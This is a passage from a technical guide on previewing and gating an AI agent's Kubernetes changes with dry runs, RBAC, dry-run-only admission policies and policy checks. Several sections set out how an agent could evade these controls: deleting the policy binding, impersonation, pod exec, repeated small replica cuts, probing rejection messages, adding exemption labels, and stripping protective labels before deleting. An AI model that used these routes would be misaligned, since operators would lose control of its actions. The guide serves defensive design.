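An object's first switch from client-side to server-side apply needs extra care. According to support.tools' *Kubernetes apply client side vs server side*, the first server-side apply takes over the fields listed in the last-applied annotation, but a field that someone has changed in another way, such as a scaled replica count, raises a conflict. The unresolved dry-run bug that Red Hat recorded also affects this switch, so the preview isn't fully reliable. It is safer for a person to make the switch, with no other edits, before the agent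 starts working on the object.

### Destructive edits in the output

Several of the most harmful edits are easy to see in a diff, provided that the reviewer knows what the field does:

- A change from `replicas: 6` to `replicas: 0` takes two lines and stops the application entirely.
- A removed container appears as a block of minus lines that starts within the `containers` list. It may be a helper that collects logs or encrypts traffic, and the main program may run without it for some time before anyone notices.
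- A removed volume appears as minus lines under `volumes` and usually under `volumeMounts` too. The application loses access to the files stored there.
- A widened role can be a single changed line, such as `- get` becoming `- '*'` under `verbs`. That line gives every holder of the role every verb on the listed kinds of object.

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk. A gate that sends only large diffs for human review would let the first and last of these through.

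Other edits produce an error instead of a diff. The API server rejects changes to some fields of an existing object, such as a Deployment's selector, which determines which Pods belong to it. A preview of such an edit fails with the message `field is immutable` and an exit code above 1. The agent may then propose deleting and recreating the Deployment, which is much more dangerous than the original edit and needs a new review.

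A valid-looking edit can also fail because of a default value. In the Kubernetes guide's example, a Deployment's file doesn't specify an update strategy, so the API server fills in `RollingUpdate` and some related settings. If the author later changes only the type to `Recreate`, apply fails because the old settings remain in the live object and are invalid with the new type. Setting `rollingUpdate` to `null` in the file clears the old settings.

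### What the output leaves out

`kubectl diff` compares only the objects in the files it receives. If an agent deletes a manifest from a directory, the diff of that directory doesn't show the object, and an ordinary `kubectl apply` leaves it in the cluster. `kubectl apply --prune` deletes previously applied objects that no longer have a manifest. `kubectl diff --prune` includes those objects in its output, with a minus sign on every line.

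Pruning is still an alpha feature, and the Kubernetes guide warns that it can delete objects unexpectedly if the flags change between runs or if someone runs it on a subdirectory. The preview needs the same directory, label selector and allowlist (the kinds of object that kubectl may prune) as the real command. Even then, a diff can exit with code 0 after the pruning check has failed, because in the 1.28 source code kubectl only logs a warning if it can't work out what pruning would delete. The newer form of pruning, which tracks each group of objects in an ApplySet, has a flag in `kubectl apply` but none among the documented options of `kubectl diff` for version 1.36. The guide recommends deleting objects manually with `kubectl delete -f`, which is also easier to review.

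**Secret values.** A Secret object holds passwords, keys and similar data. kubectl replaces its values with asterisks and marks a changed value as `*** (before)` and `*** (after)`. A reviewer can tell that the agent changed a password but not whether the new one is right. The `--show-secrets` option turns masking off, so it is unsuitable for a gate whose output goes to a model or a chat channel.

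Masking is also incomplete. The 1.28 code masks only the `data` field of a Secret, and if pruning would delete a Secret, it prints that Secret unmasked. The last-applied annotation can also leak data. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45737* (2026), a security advisory, explains that the annotation may contain a Secret's raw data if someone used client-side apply. Argo CD's server-side diff masked the data itself but exposed the copy in the annotation. NVD's *CVE-2026-45737* (2026), the entry in the US vulnerability database, lists fixes in Argo CD 3.2.12, 3.3.10 and 3.4.2. The flaw was in Argo CD, but kubectl's 1.28 masking code doesn't mask the annotation either, so kubectl would print it if it fell within the context lines. kubectl doesn't mask passwords in ConfigMaps or in a Deployment's environment variables.

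**Unchanged fields.** `diff` prints three lines of context on each side of a change. In the `checkout` output, `replicas: 6` falls between the two blocks, so the reviewer sees the larger request but not how many copies it applies to. To print the whole object with the changes marked, the gate can ask for more context:

```
KUBECTL_EXTERNAL_DIFF="diff -N -U 1000" kubectl diff -f checkout.yaml
```

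Setting `KUBECTL_EXTERNAL_DIFF` drops kubectl's default diff options, so the command needs to include `-N`. Without it, the output for a new object would be only a file name. For Secrets, the default number of context lines is safer, because showing the whole object would include the last-applied annotation. kubectl hides the ownership records unless the command includes `--show-managed-fields`.

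**Commands other than apply.** `kubectl diff` previews `kubectl apply` and nothing else. A patch, a scale command or a delete command needs its own server-side dry run. For a patch, the gate can build the comparison itself:

```
kubectl get deployment checkout -n shop -o yaml > live.yaml
kubectl patch deployment checkout -n shop --patch-file change.yaml \
  --dry-run=server -o yaml > future.yaml
diff -u live.yaml future.yaml
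```

These commands don't pin the resourceVersion, so the gate should read the live object again at the end and start over if the value has changed. They also don't mask Secrets. This method can't diff the agent's other proposal, `kubectl delete namespace shop-old`, because a dry run of a deletion returns no future object to compare.

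## Letting the agent preview changes without letting it make them

An account that can run `kubectl diff` on the Deployment `checkout` can also change that Deployment. According to the Kubernetes documentation, authorization for dry-run and real requests is identical, so sending a dry run requires permission to make the real change. RBAC checks only the sender, the verb and the object, and adding `dryRun=All` to a request changes none of them. For an existing object, `kubectl diff` sends its dry run as a patch, even though the command looks read-only.

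This role is enough to preview the agent's new manifest:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: preview-checkout
  namespace: shop
rules:
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["get", "patch"]
```

kubectl needs `get` to read the live object and `patch` to request the future one. With the same two verbs, the agent can run `kubectl apply` and change the image, memory request and environment of a running payment service. The `resourceNames` line confines the damage to one Deployment, but RBAC has no field that confines a rule to dry runs. Previewing an object that doesn't exist yet takes `create` as well, and RBAC can't limit `create` to particular names.

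A dry run is harder to justify for the deletion of `shop-old`. The agent's account would need `delete` permission on that namespace, and the dry run would return only an acceptance or an error. Listing the namespace's contents requires only read permission and gives a reviewer more information, so the agent's role can omit `delete`.

### Read-only pipelines that could not preview

Many teams give automated tools an account with only the verbs `get`, `list` and `watch`. Robusta's *Read-Only Service Account*, a documentation page for a Kubernetes operations tool, gives administrators steps to create such an account and verify that its role lacks `create`, `delete`, `patch` and `update`. An agent with this account could find out why `checkout` keeps crashing but couldn't preview a fix.

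People have run into this limit in ordinary deployment pipelines. Helm installs packaged applications on Kubernetes, and its helm-diff plugin shows what an upgrade would change. In *plugin requires PATCH verb when using three way merge*, seboudry (2023) described pipelines that used a read-only service account to display changes. The plugin required `patch` permission when the user turned on three-way merge, which uses the live object as well as the old and new manifests.

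Users of Pulumi, a tool for defining infrastructure in ordinary programming languages, had the same surprise after an upgrade. In the GitHub issue *"pulumi preview" needs 'patch' permission when SSA is enabled*, a team ran `pulumi preview` with read-only credentials. Version 3.22.0 of Pulumi's Kubernetes component then made server-side apply the default, and the API server refused the preview because the account could not patch a ConfigMap named `aws-auth`. The team had pinned the previous version, but another Pulumi package loaded the new one. The reporter concluded that the preview was trying to modify data. The error message did not show otherwise, because it is the same for a dry run as for a real patch.

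Pulumi replied that an accurate preview strictly requires `patch` permission, and that other users had pushed for a way to filter previews by verb, apparently without result. Pulumi's release notes, reproduced in GitLab's *Update dependency @pulumi/kubernetes to v3.30.2*, show that Pulumi withdrew the new default in version 3.22.1 because it was causing problems for some users. Pulumi restored it in version 4.

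Pulumi's *Managing Resources with Server-Side Apply* still says that previews compare inputs and can therefore run with restricted permissions. *Documentation on SSA preview is incorrect* (rquitales, 2024), a report by a project member, disputes this, and the refused preview supports the report. A tool that only compares its own inputs doesn't need `patch` permission, but it has the same gaps as a client dry run.

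### Four ways to divide the permissions

Since Kubernetes offers no preview permission, a team has to put the write verbs somewhere the agent can't misuse them.

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A pipeline with its own identity previews the agent's manifest | The agent has no credentials that can write to the cluster | The team has to build the pipeline and guard its credentials |
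| The agent's account has write verbs, but an admission policy rejects everything except dry runs | The agent can preview directly, and its real writes fail | One policy stands between the agent and the cluster |
| The preview runs on a copy of the cluster | The agent's mistakes stay in the copy | The team has to keep the copy accurate |
| The agent only opens pull requests | Nothing changes until someone merges | Fixes take longer, and another identity still has to run the preview |

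A preview pipeline should accept the manifest as data and build the kubectl command itself. If the agent can supply kubectl options or edit the pipeline's script, it can use the pipeline's write access. The pipeline should also restrict the kinds and namespaces it accepts, because its output can show the agent objects that the agent's own account can't read.

The pipeline also needs a network route to the API server. In an undated thread in Pulumi's community archive, a user describes running previews on a build system, merging the pull request if the diff looked good, and applying the change from a machine on the company's private network. The previews stopped working because they couldn't reach the cluster. The user saw server-side apply as the way forward and decided to connect the build machines to the private network. This gave the build system, which runs code from many people, a path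 to the cluster.

On a copy of the cluster, the agent can actually apply the new `checkout`, delete `shop-old` and observe what the controllers do. However, a diff run there uses the copy's objects, which may be out of date. If an autoscaler has raised the real `checkout` to 8 replicas and the copy still has 6, the diff compares the new manifest with the outdated 6-replica version. The copy also needs its own credentials for outside services. Otherwise, a copied controller that manages the company's domain names, for example, could change the real ones.

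Pull requests keep the agent away from the API server, provided that it can't merge them. An agent with merge rights can change the cluster through the GitOps controller. If the repository also contains the pipeline's definition, a pull request could alter the preview script, and some build systems would run the altered script with the preview credentials before anyone has reviewed it. Pull requests also can't fix an object that isn't managed from Git, and an abandoned namespace like `shop-old` may well be one.

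A team that already uses GitOps has little reason to give its agent write verbs, because a pull request and a pipeline preview cover most of the work. The dry-run-only account suits an agent that works interactively, submitting a manifest, reading the error and correcting the file within seconds.

### A policy that admits only dry runs

RBAC permissions don't distinguish a dry run from a real change, but admission rules can. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is a rule, written in the expression language CEL, that the API server itself evaluates at admission. The Kubernetes API reference defines the CEL variable `request` as the attributes of the `AdmissionRequest` structure. *Add admission api changes to dry run kep*, a revision of Kubernetes' dry-run proposal, gives that structure an optional boolean field, `dryRun`, which defaults to false. A rule can therefore test `request.dryRun`.

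Suppose the agent runs under the service account `ops-agent` in a namespace called `agents`. The following policy is an untested example built from those definitions:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: ops-agent-dry-run-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["*"]
      apiVersions: ["*"]
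      operations: ["*"]
      resources: ["*/*"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: sent-by-ops-agent
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      "system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent"
  validations:
  - expression: "has(request.dryRun) && request.dryRun"
    message: "ops-agent may only send dry runs"
    reason: Forbidden
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
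metadata:
  name: ops-agent-dry-run-only
spec:
  policyName: ops-agent-dry-run-only
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The resource rule matches every kind of object, and the match condition limits the policy to requests from the agent's account. The validation passes only if `dryRun` is present and true, so a request without the field counts as a real change. The expression also works for delete requests, where the submitted object is null, because it doesn't refer to that object. The second document is the binding, and Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* explains that a policy does nothing without one.

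If the agent forgets the dry-run flag, it should receive an error like this:

```
ValidatingAdmissionPolicy 'ops-agent-dry-run-only' with binding
'ops-agent-dry-run-only' denied request: ops-agent may only send dry runs
```

The operators should install and test the policy before they give the account any write verbs on real applications. For the test, they can let the account create Deployments in an empty namespace, send a dry run, which should succeed, and then send the same request for real, which should fail. The command `kubectl auth can-i` can't replace this test because it checks only authorization, so for `ops-agent` it would print "yes" for a patch that the policy then rejects. It works well for checking a read-only account, which is what Robusta recommends it for.

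### Where the policy can fail

The easiest mistake is to write a rule that covers too few requests. The examples in the Kubernetes documentation match the operations `CREATE` and `UPDATE`. Admission treats a patch as an update, so a rule copied from them would stop a real patch to `checkout`, but it would let an agent with the `delete` verb remove `shop-old`. The resource pattern `"*"` covers objects but not subresources, which are separate addresses for particular operations on an object. `kubectl scale` writes to the subresource `deployments/scale`, so a rule that uses `"*"` instead of `"*/*"` would let the agent scale `checkout` to zero if its role allowed that.

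An agent could also get around a narrow rule by opening a shell in a running container. DevOpsCube's *How to Implement Native Admission Policies in Kubernetes* notes that admission also handles connect requests, the type that `kubectl exec` makes. The policy above rejects them because they have no dry-run form. A read-only role doesn't always block them. In November 2024 the security blogger raesene demonstrated on Kubernetes 1.31 that a user with only `get`, `list` and `watch` could run commands in a Pod if the role included `pods/exec`. kubectl had switched to WebSockets for these connections, and a WebSocket connection begins with a GET request. On version 1.29, the API server had rejected the same command because the user lacked `create`. The agent's role should leave out `pods/exec`, `pods/attach` and `pods/portforward` regardless of what the policy covers.

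As with webhooks, `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the API server can't evaluate the policy, for example because an expression causes an error. `Ignore` could let a real write through. The default, `Fail`, could block engineers and controllers along with the agent if the error is in the match condition, because the API server evaluates that condition for writes from every sender. If the policy's validation expression returns false, the outcome depends on the binding. `Deny` rejects the request, but with only `Warn` or `Audit`, the API server reports the violation and allows the change.

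Anyone who can edit the policy or its binding can switch the protection off. No ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can prevent this, because Kubernetes exempts policies and bindings from these checks so that a bad rule can't lock administrators out of the cluster. An agent with permission to delete bindings could remove this one with a real request and then make any change its role allows. A role with wildcards for API groups, kinds and verbs includes that permission, so the agent's role should list specific kinds. If the policy comes from a Git repository, the agent shouldn't be able to merge changes there.

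The policy also matches only one user name, so an agent that can act under another identity could bypass it. The RBAC verb `impersonate` lets an account send requests as another user, and the API server then evaluates those requests under that user's name. Access to the `serviceaccounts/token` subresource lets an account obtain credentials for service accounts.

A dry-run patch can reveal data even when it changes nothing. An agent with `patch` but not `get` on Secrets could send an empty patch as a dry run and receive the passwords in the response. The policy would allow the request. Ordinary reads skip admission, so only RBAC can limit them. A team should therefore treat `patch` on any kind of object as permission to read it.

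The policy also can't prevent changes when a server handles a dry run incorrectly. An OpenShift server deleted an image stream tag during a preview, and this policy would have admitted that request because it was marked as a dry run. Extension API servers also run admission themselves, so the policy may not apply to the resource kinds they serve. The agent's role should exclude those kinds unless the team has tested them.

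The policy also blocks legitimate writes that the agent may need for its own operation, such as renewing a Lease, an object that copies of a program use to agree on which one is active. The Kubernetes documentation includes a match condition that exempts Leases, but each exemption allows the agent to make some real changes. Using a separate account for the agent's internal records keeps the policy simple.

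### When a different identity applies the change

Under the dry-run-only policy, `ops-agent` can't apply its own proposals, so another account has to. Preview pipelines usually use separate accounts for previewing and applying too, because the team wants the preview account to have less access. The API server can then respond differently to the same manifest, because some rules depend on which account sends the request.

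CEL rules can read the sender's name and groups in `request.userInfo` and use the variable `authorizer` to check what else the sender may do. One of the documentation's examples skips requests from the group `system:nodes`, which contains the cluster's machines. Suppose the shop's operators have a policy that lets only release managers change an image. The preview of `checkout` fails under the pipeline's account, although a release manager could apply the manifest. If the operators exempt the pipeline, the preview passes, but an ordinary engineer who tries to apply the change gets an error.

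A mismatch of that kind wastes time but doesn't change the cluster. Mutating webhooks are more dangerous because they also receive the sender's identity and can use it to decide what to add. If a webhook adds a container only to Deployments submitted by the GitOps controller, a preview run under any other account won't show that container, and the reviewer will approve a Deployment that differs from the one Kubernetes will store.

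Under RBAC, the API server normally refuses to let an account write a role with permissions that the account itself lacks, so that people can't grant themselves new powers. A preview account with few permissions therefore can't preview a broad role, even though an administrator could create it.

Operators can find identity-dependent rules among the built-in policies with a text search:

```
kubectl get validatingadmissionpolicies -o yaml | grep -nE 'userInfo|authorizer'
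```

Webhooks and separate policy engines store their rules elsewhere, so they need a separate search. If that search finds a relevant rule, the gate could run its preview under the identity that will apply the change. That removes the mismatch but gives the gate's preview step full write access. Impersonation has the same drawback, since RBAC can't limit `impersonate` to dry runs either. A safer compromise is to keep the restricted account for the agent's early attempts and have the applying account do one more dry run before a person approves the result.

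## Evaluating policy against the proposed change

A dry run and a diff show what would change in `checkout`, and policy evaluation checks whether the team's rules allow it. The API server can run this check during a dry run, or an offline tool can run it using only the file. The same rule can produce different results because the offline tool has less information about the change.

### Offline evaluation of the manifest

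Conftest tests configuration files of many kinds, including Kubernetes manifests. Authors write its rules in Rego, the language of the policy project Open Policy Agent. This rule requires every Deployment to name a cost center:

```rego
package main

deny contains msg if {
  input.kind == "Deployment"
  not input.metadata.annotations["example.com/cost-center"]
  msg := "Deployments must name a cost center"
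}
```

Here `input` is the file as written. The agent's manifest lacks the annotation because a mutating webhook adds it at admission, so `conftest test checkout.yaml` reports a failure even though the stored object would comply. The opposite error, which does more harm, can occur when a webhook adds a container that breaks a rule and the offline check still passes.

Running the tool on the output of a dry run closes most of this gap:

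```
kubectl apply --dry-run=server -f checkout.yaml -o yaml > future.yaml &&
  conftest test future.yaml
```

The `&&` keeps the second command from running if the dry run fails. Otherwise Conftest would test an empty file and reject nothing. With only one file, a rule can't compare the future object with the live one. Conftest's *Options* describes a `--combine` flag that loads several files into one input, which makes the comparison possible. The `--data` flag supplies outside information, such as a list of approved image registries.

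Gatekeeper is a policy engine that runs in the cluster as a webhook, and its command-line tool gator evaluates the same rules offline. A ConstraintTemplate holds the logic of a rule, and a Constraint sets where it applies. According to Gatekeeper's *The gator CLI*, `gator test` can expand a Deployment into the Pod it would produce and check that Pod against the Pod rules, if someone has written an ExpansionTemplate for it. `gator test` has no information about the request, so rules that depend on the sender or the operation need `gator verify`, which runs them on prepared test cases. These can include an AdmissionReview, the message that the API server sends to webhooks.

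Kyverno's command-line tool takes a policy and a manifest:

```
kyverno apply policy.yaml --resource checkout.yaml
```

Kyverno's *apply* describes how to supply information that the manifest lacks. One file can contain the sender's name and roles, and another can contain namespace labels and the operation. The tool also evaluates a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy without a cluster. However, the page lists no separate option for supplying an object's previous version, so a rule about the size of a change is better tested in the API server.

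All three tools work without cluster credentials, so an agent can correct its file before sending any request. However, they depend on a copy of the rules, which can fall behind the cluster. Kyverno (2026) deprecated its older policy kind, ClusterPolicy, in version 1.19 and expects to remove it in version 1.20, around November 2026. The replacement, ValidatingPolicy, uses CEL. A gate that still tests files against ClusterPolicies after the upgrade could enforce rules that the cluster no longer has and miss newer ones.

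### Evaluation during a dry run

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy runs after mutating admission, so it evaluates the object with its default values and added fields. Besides the request's details and the sender's permissions, Kubernetes makes these variables available to the CEL expression:

- `object`, the new version of the object, which is null for a deletion
- `oldObject`, the existing version, which is null for a creation
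- `namespaceObject`, the namespace that contains the object
- `params`, an optional object with settings for the rule

The expression can't look up any other object. A rule could reject `checkout` for requesting too much memory, but it couldn't add up the requests of every Deployment in `shop`.

Policy engines that run as webhooks can read more. Gatekeeper can keep copies of objects that operators select for its rules to consult, and `gator sync test` checks whether the selection covers the data each template declares it needs. Kyverno policies can call outside services over HTTP. According to CNCF's *Announcing Kyverno release 1.18* (2026), version 1.18 newly restricts these calls by default, blocking unsafe addresses and disabling the calls for policies that belong to a single namespace. With either engine, the verdict depends on data that can change between the preview and the real request.

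Kubernetes 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) released on August 26, is the current version in October 2026, and Kubernetes has scheduled 1.38 for December 16. Two recent additions affect previews:

A **MutatingAdmissionPolicy** changes objects at admission with CEL expressions, so operators don't have to run a webhook for simple edits. It was alpha in Kubernetes 1.32, beta in 1.34 and stable in 1.36 (Kubernetes, *KEP-3962*, 2023), and is on by default (Kubernetes, *Mutating Admission Policy*). The API server evaluates the expression itself, so a dry run includes the edit without calling an outside service that could refuse the preview. An offline check of the original file misses the edit.

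In version 1.36, Kubernetes (2026) introduced policies that the API server loads from files on disk, and the feature reached beta in 1.37. Unlike policies created through the API, these can forbid changes to other policies and bindings. They can't use parameters, but the dry-run-only policy uses none, so it could be stored in a file, where an agent with too many permissions couldn't change it. In a cluster with several API servers, each loads its own files, so if the files differ, one server could accept a preview and another could reject the real request. Operators also have to search the files separately, because `kubectl get` lists only what the API stores.

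### Deny, Warn and Audit

The binding of a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy sets what happens when a request breaks the rule. `Deny` rejects the request, `Warn` accepts it and adds a warning to the response, and `Audit` accepts it and records the violation in the API server's audit log. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* notes that a binding can't combine `Deny` with `Warn`, because the sender would receive the same message twice.

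Suppose the operators have a rule that image changes to payment services need a release ticket, and they have bound it with `Warn` while they try it out. A dry run of `checkout` might then print:

```
Warning: Validation failed for ValidatingAdmissionPolicy 'payment-image'
with binding 'payment-image': image changes need a release ticket
deployment.apps/checkout configured (server dry run)
```

The exit status is 0, so a gate that reads only the status treats this preview as clean. With `Audit`, even the warning is missing, and the output is the same as for a change that breaks no rule. Offline tools have similar gaps:

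| Command | Rule that forbids | Rule that only warns | Rule that only records |
|---|---|---|---|
| `kubectl apply --dry-run=server` | Error, exit status 1 | Warning, 0 | Nothing in the output, 0 |
| `gator test` | Violation, 1 | Violation, 0 | Violation, 0 |
| `conftest test` | Failure, 1 | Warning, 0 | Not available |
| `kyverno apply` | Failure, 1 | Set with `--warn-exit-code` | Failure, or a warning with `--audit-warn` |

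Conftest's `--fail-on-warn` option makes warnings return a nonzero exit code, but it also changes what the codes mean, so 1 indicates only warnings and 2 indicates at least one failure. `gator test` returns 1 for both violations and its own errors, but prints the errors to a separate stream. A team should confirm each code by testing a manifest that deliberately breaks a rule, using the same tool versions and options as the gate.

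The kubectl option `--warnings-as-errors` makes a server-side dry run fail if it produces a warning. The option is a poor fit for `kubectl diff` because exit status 1 already means that there are differences. A gate can also save the warnings and show them to the reviewer.

Audit-only violations take more work, because few gates can read the audit log. Operators can list the bindings that don't deny anything:

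```
kubectl get validatingadmissionpolicybindings \
  -o custom-columns=NAME:.metadata.name,ACTIONS:.spec.validationActions
```

The gate can then run those policies offline on the dry run's output, and that check does report violations. Policy engines can also record violations in report objects in the cluster, but storing a report is a side effect. A webhook that suppresses side effects during a dry run won't write one, so the preview may leave no record of the violation.

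Gatekeeper's actions are `deny`, `warn` and `dryrun`. The `dryrun` action, which is unrelated to the API server's dry run, records a violation without blocking the request. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* explains that `warn` does the same but also returns a message immediately. Operators can set a different action for each place where Gatekeeper evaluates a policy. For example, they might deny a manifest in gator but only warn at the webhook, to try out a new rule without blocking real deployments. The two results then differ by design, and an agent that sends its change directly to the cluster avoids the stricter check.

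A policy can reject an update because of a field the agent didn't change. Installing a rule doesn't change existing objects, but the rule applies to the whole object at its next update. If a new policy requires two replicas and an old Deployment has one, an agent that changes only the image gets an error about replicas. The agent may then also change the replica count, which nobody requested.

### A rule against large replica cuts

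The following policy rejects an update that removes more than half of a Deployment's replicas. The example is untested and needs a binding with `Deny` to have any effect.

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: limit-replica-cuts
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
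      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  variables:
  - name: before
    expression: "has(oldObject.spec.replicas) ? oldObject.spec.replicas : 0"
  - name: after
    expression: "has(object.spec.replicas) ? object.spec.replicas : 0"
  validations:
  - expression: "variables.after * 2 >= variables.before"
    messageExpression: >-
      'replicas would fall from ' + string(variables.before) +
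      ' to ' + string(variables.after)
```

The second resource covers `kubectl scale`, which sends a small Scale object instead of a Deployment. A Scale object omits `replicas` when the number is zero, so the variables test for the field with `has` before they read it. Working the expression through by hand gives these results:

| Before | After | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 ≥ 6 | Accepted |
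| 6 | 3 | 6 ≥ 6 | Accepted |
| 6 | 2 | 4 ≥ 6 | Rejected |
| 5 | 2 | 4 ≥ 5 | Rejected |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≥ 1 | Rejected |

The fourth row shows why the expression multiplies instead of dividing. CEL drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so `after >= before / 2` would compare 2 with 2 and accept a cut of 60 percent.

An autoscaler also writes to `deployments/scale`, and this rule would stop it from reducing 8 replicas to 3 after a busy period. A match condition can exempt the autoscaler's account.

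When someone installs the policy, the API server checks the expressions against the known fields and lists any mistakes under `status.typeChecking`. A misspelling such as `object.replicas` appears there, but the policy still takes effect, and every evaluation produces an error. The check doesn't cover custom resources or rules that use wildcards.

The error message helps an agent correct its proposal, but also helps the agent find the largest cut in replicas that the rule allows. An agent whose proposal of 2 replicas is rejected may try 3. A gate should keep the rejected attempts and show them to the reviewer along with the version that passed.

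### A rule against deleting data

The second policy rejects the deletion of a namespace or a PersistentVolumeClaim (an object that reserves disk storage) if it has the label `example.com/holds-data`. Only the central part of the policy appears here:

```yaml
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["DELETE"]
      resources: ["namespaces", "persistentvolumeclaims"]
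  validations:
  - expression: >-
      !(has(oldObject.metadata.labels) &&
      'example.com/holds-data' in oldObject.metadata.labels)
    message: "this object holds data; remove it by hand"
```

The rule has to use `oldObject` because `object` is null for delete requests, and an expression that used it would cause an error every time. Nobody could then delete any namespace or claim under the default failure policy, while under `Ignore` anyone with the `delete` verb could delete all of them.

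| Labels on the object | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Accepted |
| `team: shop` | Accepted |
| `example.com/holds-data: "true"` | Rejected |
| `example.com/holds-data: "false"` | Rejected |
| `example.com/hold-data: "true"` | Accepted |

The rule checks only whether the label exists, so it protects an object even if the label's value is `"false"`, but not if the label is misspelled, as in the last row. An agent could bypass the rule by removing the label with an update and then deleting the object. The example in Kubernetes' introduction to file-based policies prevents this by also blocking updates to protected objects. For a namespace or a claim in use, a separate rule that rejects only the removal of the label would still allow other updates.

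An offline tool cannot evaluate `kubectl delete namespace shop-old` because the command has no manifest. The gate can read the namespace and check the label directly or, for a Gatekeeper rule, put the namespace into a prepared AdmissionReview as `oldObject`. Either way, the check covers the namespace's labels but not those of the objects inside it, which controllers delete later.

### Changes that pass one at a time

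The API server evaluates each request on its own. The rule against large cuts rejects a change from 6 replicas to 1, but it accepts 6 to 3, then 3 to 2, then 2 to 1, which leaves payments running on a single replica. Ten permitted updates could reduce a Deployment from 1,000 replicas to 1. An agent could also cut the shop's capacity in half by halving ten different Deployments, since each request would pass.

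An agent can do this without bad intentions. If it is trying to save money, it may make a modest cut, find that nothing broke and repeat the step. If a cut is rejected, it may delete the Deployment and recreate it with fewer replicas, and neither of those requests is an update.

A limit on the result is harder to get around than a limit on each change. The rule `object.spec.replicas >= 4` stops the agent from scaling a Deployment below 4 replicas, however many steps it takes. Operators can set a different minimum for each namespace in a parameter object, provided that the agent can't edit it. Because the rule checks one Deployment at a time, it doesn't limit the total replicas lost across a proposal. To check that total, the gate can save the live and future versions of every object and pass them all to Conftest with `--combine`, where a rule can add up the replicas lost. For changes spread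 over a week or over several agents, the gate needs its own record of what it has already allowed.

### What nobody wrote down

If nobody labeled `shop-old` when the team stopped using it, the rule against deleting data accepts the agent's command, whatever the namespace contains. The new `checkout` manifest also passes, because the number of replicas stays at 6 and no rule mentions `PAYMENT_TIMEOUT`. The operators could require that variable in every payment service, but they would probably think to do so only after losing it once.

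Exemptions weaken policy rules. In one of the Kubernetes documentation's examples, a Deployment with the label `exempt: "true"` may use images from any registry. Kyverno's documentation shows an exception for objects labeled `color: blue`. An agent that writes the manifest can also write its labels, and could add an exemption label as a fix if it reads the policy while looking for the cause of an error. A gate should require human review of any new exemption label. Exempting namespaces by name is safer because Kubernetes protects the label that holds the name.

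A team can also write a rule for one task. This expression forbids image changes but allows other edits, a distinction that RBAC can't make:

```
object.spec.template.spec.containers.all(c,
  oldObject.spec.template.spec.containers.exists(o,
    o.name == c.name && o.image == c.image))
```

The policy check requires every container in the updated manifest to have existed before with the same image. For the agent's manifest, it compares image version 2.5.0 with 2.4.1 and returns false, so the agent has to drop the new image version or ask for permission to use it.

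Even a manifest that changed only the memory request could be wrong for the task. If `checkout` has a memory leak, its containers will eventually fill 3Gi just as they filled 1Gi. The engineer asked for the crashes to stop, and a rule about manifest fields can't test whether they will.

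## Working out what a deletion will remove

The agent's second proposal is one command, and its preview is one line:

```
$ kubectl delete namespace shop-old --dry-run=server
namespace "shop-old" deleted (server dry run)
```

In this example, `shop-old` contains three Deployments, nine Pods and a database with three disks. The real command would destroy all of them, but none appears in the output. Whoever approves the deletion needs a separate list of what depends on the namespace.

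### Why the preview names only one object

A delete request targets a single object. After the API server removes that object or marks it for removal, controllers send further requests to delete the objects that belonged to it, but a dry run never triggers those requests.

The response to a real deletion contains little more than the dry-run response. Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows the API server's response to deleting a running Deployment, which is a status record that gives the Deployment's name, group, kind and UID but doesn't mention its Pods. kubectl shortens this to one line. In July 2024, totegamma (2024) asked kubectl's developers to add the namespace to the dry-run output because a line such as `deployment.apps "myapp" deleted` could refer to several objects.

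The line doesn't identify the cluster either. The British Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2020-09-21* (2020) describes a script that was supposed to delete a test cluster but deleted components of the production cluster because its kubectl context, the setting that selects a cluster, was wrong. Some users lost access to services, the monitoring tools went down, and the full recovery took 3 hours and 14 minutes. A dry run against the wrong cluster succeeds if an object with the same name exists there, so a gate should print the cluster's name next to the preview.

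A dry-run delete is more informative when the command selects objects by label or with `--all`. kubectl then prints a line for each object it would try to delete, which can reveal a selector that matches too many objects.

### Owner references and cascading deletion

Many objects record which object they belong to. A Deployment creates a ReplicaSet, an object that keeps a set number of identical Pods running, and the ReplicaSet creates the Pods. Each Pod then has an owner reference like this:

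```yaml
ownerReferences:
- apiVersion: apps/v1
  kind: ReplicaSet
  name: web-5d9c7b
  uid: 4f1d20c6-7a35-4c0e-9d51-0b6a2f8e31aa
  controller: true
  blockOwnerDeletion: true
```

The garbage collector is a controller that deletes objects whose owners no longer exist. If someone deletes the Deployment, the garbage collector deletes the ReplicaSet and then the Pods. This is cascading deletion, and kubectl's `--cascade` option sets how it works:

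| Value | The owner | Its dependents |
|---|---|---|
| `background` (default) | Disappears at once | The garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
| `foreground` | Stays visible, marked for deletion, until its dependents are gone | The garbage collector deletes them first |
| `orphan` | Disappears | They stay, and Pods keep running |

Foreground deletion can finish while some dependents still exist. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, it waits only for dependents that have `blockOwnerDeletion: true` and are in the garbage collector's cache. The cache can be missing objects of kinds that the collector failed to list and objects created during the deletion.

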